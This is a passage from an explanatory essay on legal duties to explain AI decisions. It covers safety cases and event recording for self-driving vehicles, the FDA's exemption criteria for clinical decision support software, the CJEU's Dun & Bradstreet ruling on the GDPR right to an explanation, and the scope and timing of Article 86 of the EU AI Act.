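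Mileage alone can hardly prove that self-driving vehicles are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but after each major software update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

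The published outlines of the rules don't include a duty to explain individual driving decisions. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, lists six groups of draft provisions, covering driving performance, interactions with users, the manufacturer's management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment.

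The manufacturer has to explain its reasoning about safety. Under a British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. Amendments proposed in June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have them describe how the system responds to failures and document the limits of their simulation tools. A manufacturer could include heat maps or written reasoning in its safety case, but could also rely on tests of a network that nobody can interpret. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the approach as "technology neutral".

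The recording requirement may help investigators more than any duty to explain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from May to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after. In Tempe, that would have covered the entire 5.6 seconds between the first detection and the impact. But images don't show how the software classified what was in front of the car. Investigators would also need the intermediate results, if the system produces any, or the exact version of the network so that they could run the images through it again.

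Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports much of the draft but warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in later, so the organisation wants independent experts to check the claims. It also wants incident reports to state whether the car was outside the conditions it was designed for, whether a system failed, whether the car asked a person to intervene, and whether someone was assisting remotely. Companies would also have to report miles driven, because a crash count means little without them. Most of this information describes what happened, so a manufacturer can supply it even if it can't explain how its network chose a path.

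## What the law requires to be explained

The new global driving rules require manufacturers to justify a vehicle's safety to the authorities. Other laws deal with explanations of individual outputs and decisions. US law on clinical software covers explanations that a doctor may need before acting, to decide whether to trust the software's recommendation. Two European rights cover explanations that someone may need after a company has turned them down, to contest the decision.

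### When clinical software escapes regulation

In the US, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which brings it under the FDA's rules. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that helps professionals decide. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, interprets the four conditions that such software must meet:

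1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

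Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA doesn't review it before hospitals start using it. In effect, Congress replaced the regulator's review with the doctor's ability to check a recommendation. The government can still regulate a product as a device if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

Hospitals may lose less protection than this suggests, because the FDA has often reviewed AI-based devices without a clinical trial. The bigger weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask for evidence that doctors catch more errors. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians using a biased model did little better when heat maps showed its fault.

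### What counts as a basis

The FDA recommends that developers tell professionals:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected data

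Much of this is information about data and tests. The general method can be statistical modelling, a panel of experts or machine learning, and the FDA doesn't ask developers to publish a model's weights. A developer could therefore supply most of the list even for a network that nobody can interpret. A doctor could use the list to judge whether the patients in the studies resembled their own patient, and defenders of tested performance would want to know that too.

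But data and test results may not be enough to meet the fourth condition. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. The program still fails the condition because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the records or which variables mattered most for the recommendation. They also have no details of how the developers separated training data from validation data, or of how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.

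Only the last of these objections is about the model's reasons. The developer of a black-box model might answer it with a post hoc explanation, such as a list of the features with the highest SHAP scores. The FDA sets no test for whether such a list is faithful, so an unfaithful one could make the software look easier to review than it is.

In an example that passes, software uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options, such as a breathing test. The doctor learns how the software collects and analyses the step data, sees the patient's figures beside those of similar patients, and gets a warning if days are missing. A doctor who knows that the patient has had a sprained ankle can disregard the low step count. As with the asthma rule, the doctor has a fact that the model lacked, and only needs to know which information the model used to recognise that the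 fact matters.

### Emergencies and images

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition however well its developers explain it. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. A sepsis alert is therefore a device even if, like Epic's first model, it is a logistic regression that an expert could read.

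The FDA also describes pairs of similar programs that it would treat differently. It would not enforce the device rules against the programs on the left, although each may give a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

| Device rules not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
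| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan it | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic back pain | Recommends a type of care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

The first three rows show roughly where urgency begins, but there is no general definition. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says that the FDA left open which decisions are "time critical". In January 2026 the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth, which Covington expects to make little difference to what the FDA regulates. The limit fits better under the fourth condition because the problem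 is a lack of time to check.

The last row follows from the first condition. Software has to meet all four conditions, so a good explanation can't make up for analysing an image. Another of the FDA's examples is software that ranks possible diagnoses of an abnormality from its size, shape and appearance in an image. The FDA treats it as meeting the third and fourth conditions, so a doctor can review its basis, but the software is still a device. CheXNet would also be a device, with or without heat maps.

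A radiologist's written report, by contrast, counts as medical information. The invented pneumonia score, which adds points for a hazy patch, fever and low oxygen, could therefore meet the first condition if a radiologist reported the patch, but not if the software found the patch itself. The FDA's stated reason is that it has long regulated image software as devices, not that images are hard to explain. The rule still fits Cinà and colleagues' view that doctors can judge explanations more easily when each input has a clear meaning, as in health records.

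### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how the customer, whom it calls CK, tried to find out why.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets, it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

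The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain how the company had reached the score. There was also evidence that the information was wrong, because the score CK was given indicated very good credit, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

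The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged this, and a second court asked an expert what the company still had to tell her. The expert said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

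The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough by itself. The company had to make clear which of her personal data it had used, however complex the calculation was. If the real assessment differed from the score it had sent her, the company had to explain the difference. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result.

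The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, not just plausible, so a post hoc approximation might not be enough. A readable model makes a faithful explanation easier to give, but the company still has to make it short and clear. A point score with six findings might be clear enough as it stands, but the readable pneumonia model, with its 56 terms, probably would not be.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the actual calculation, even if the person never sees the formula.

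### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. An explanation can be true and still be of little use for that. Suppose a company calculates

score = 2 × years at current address + monthly income in hundreds of euros

and requires 30 points. An applicant with an income of €1,800 has lived at the same address for 8 years, but the company's records say 3. The score comes out as 6 + 18 = 24, and the company refuses the contract. With the right number of years it would have been 16 + 18 = 34.

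The company could truthfully say either that the applicant would have needed €600 more income or that three more years at the same address would have been enough, but only the second statement would lead the applicant to the mistake. This is why it matters that the company must also make clear which data it used, and that the GDPR separately lets people see their data and check it for errors.

Someone contesting a decision needs a faithful explanation more than someone checking an answer does. A reader can look up Einstein's birthplace without knowing how the model found it. Because CK had no way to look up whether she would pay her future bills, she could only challenge how the company had made its decision, and a false explanation would have led her to challenge the wrong thing.

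Test results can't replace this kind of explanation. If a credit model that is right 95 percent of the time refuses an applicant, the applicant still doesn't know whether the refusal is one of the errors or whether it was based on an outdated address. The applicant may also be able to challenge an accurate prediction if the company had no right to use some of the data.

The experiments in which explanations failed to help people catch errors are less relevant here. A rejected applicant has only one case to examine, a strong reason to examine it and perhaps weeks to do so, and can ask a lawyer or the data protection authority for help. But this help comes after the decision. That may be acceptable for a phone contract, but a patient wrongly sent home from hospital could die before anyone contested the decision.

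### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not normally apply to a diagnosis that a doctor makes after considering a model's output. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which people take part (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

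This duty falls on the organisation using the system, which may know little about how the model works. The duty may also be less demanding than the one in CK's case. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant that software ranked their CV 40th out of 50 and that a manager interviewed only the top ten. This describes the software's role and shows the applicant what to challenge, but it doesn't explain why the CV came 40th. It is unclear whether courts will require more.

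The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which sets out sensitive uses such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but the right does not cover it. EU or national law can make further exceptions. Article 86 also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

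Most diagnostic devices fall outside Article 86 because the Act classifies them as high-risk through Annex I, which lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A patient therefore can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a diagnosis just because the hospital used a high-risk device like CheXNet. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, recognises that some systems fall under both Annex I and Annex III. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a likely example, since Annex III covers that use.

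When the right begins is less clear. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties attached to them, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on a literal reading people already have the right. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't yet apply. An organisation could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

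Under the amended European Union rules, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of an unchanged model are treated as if they were already on the market. If an employer bought recruitment software in 2026 and its design stayed the same, an applicant it rejected in 2029 might still have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if the design never changes.
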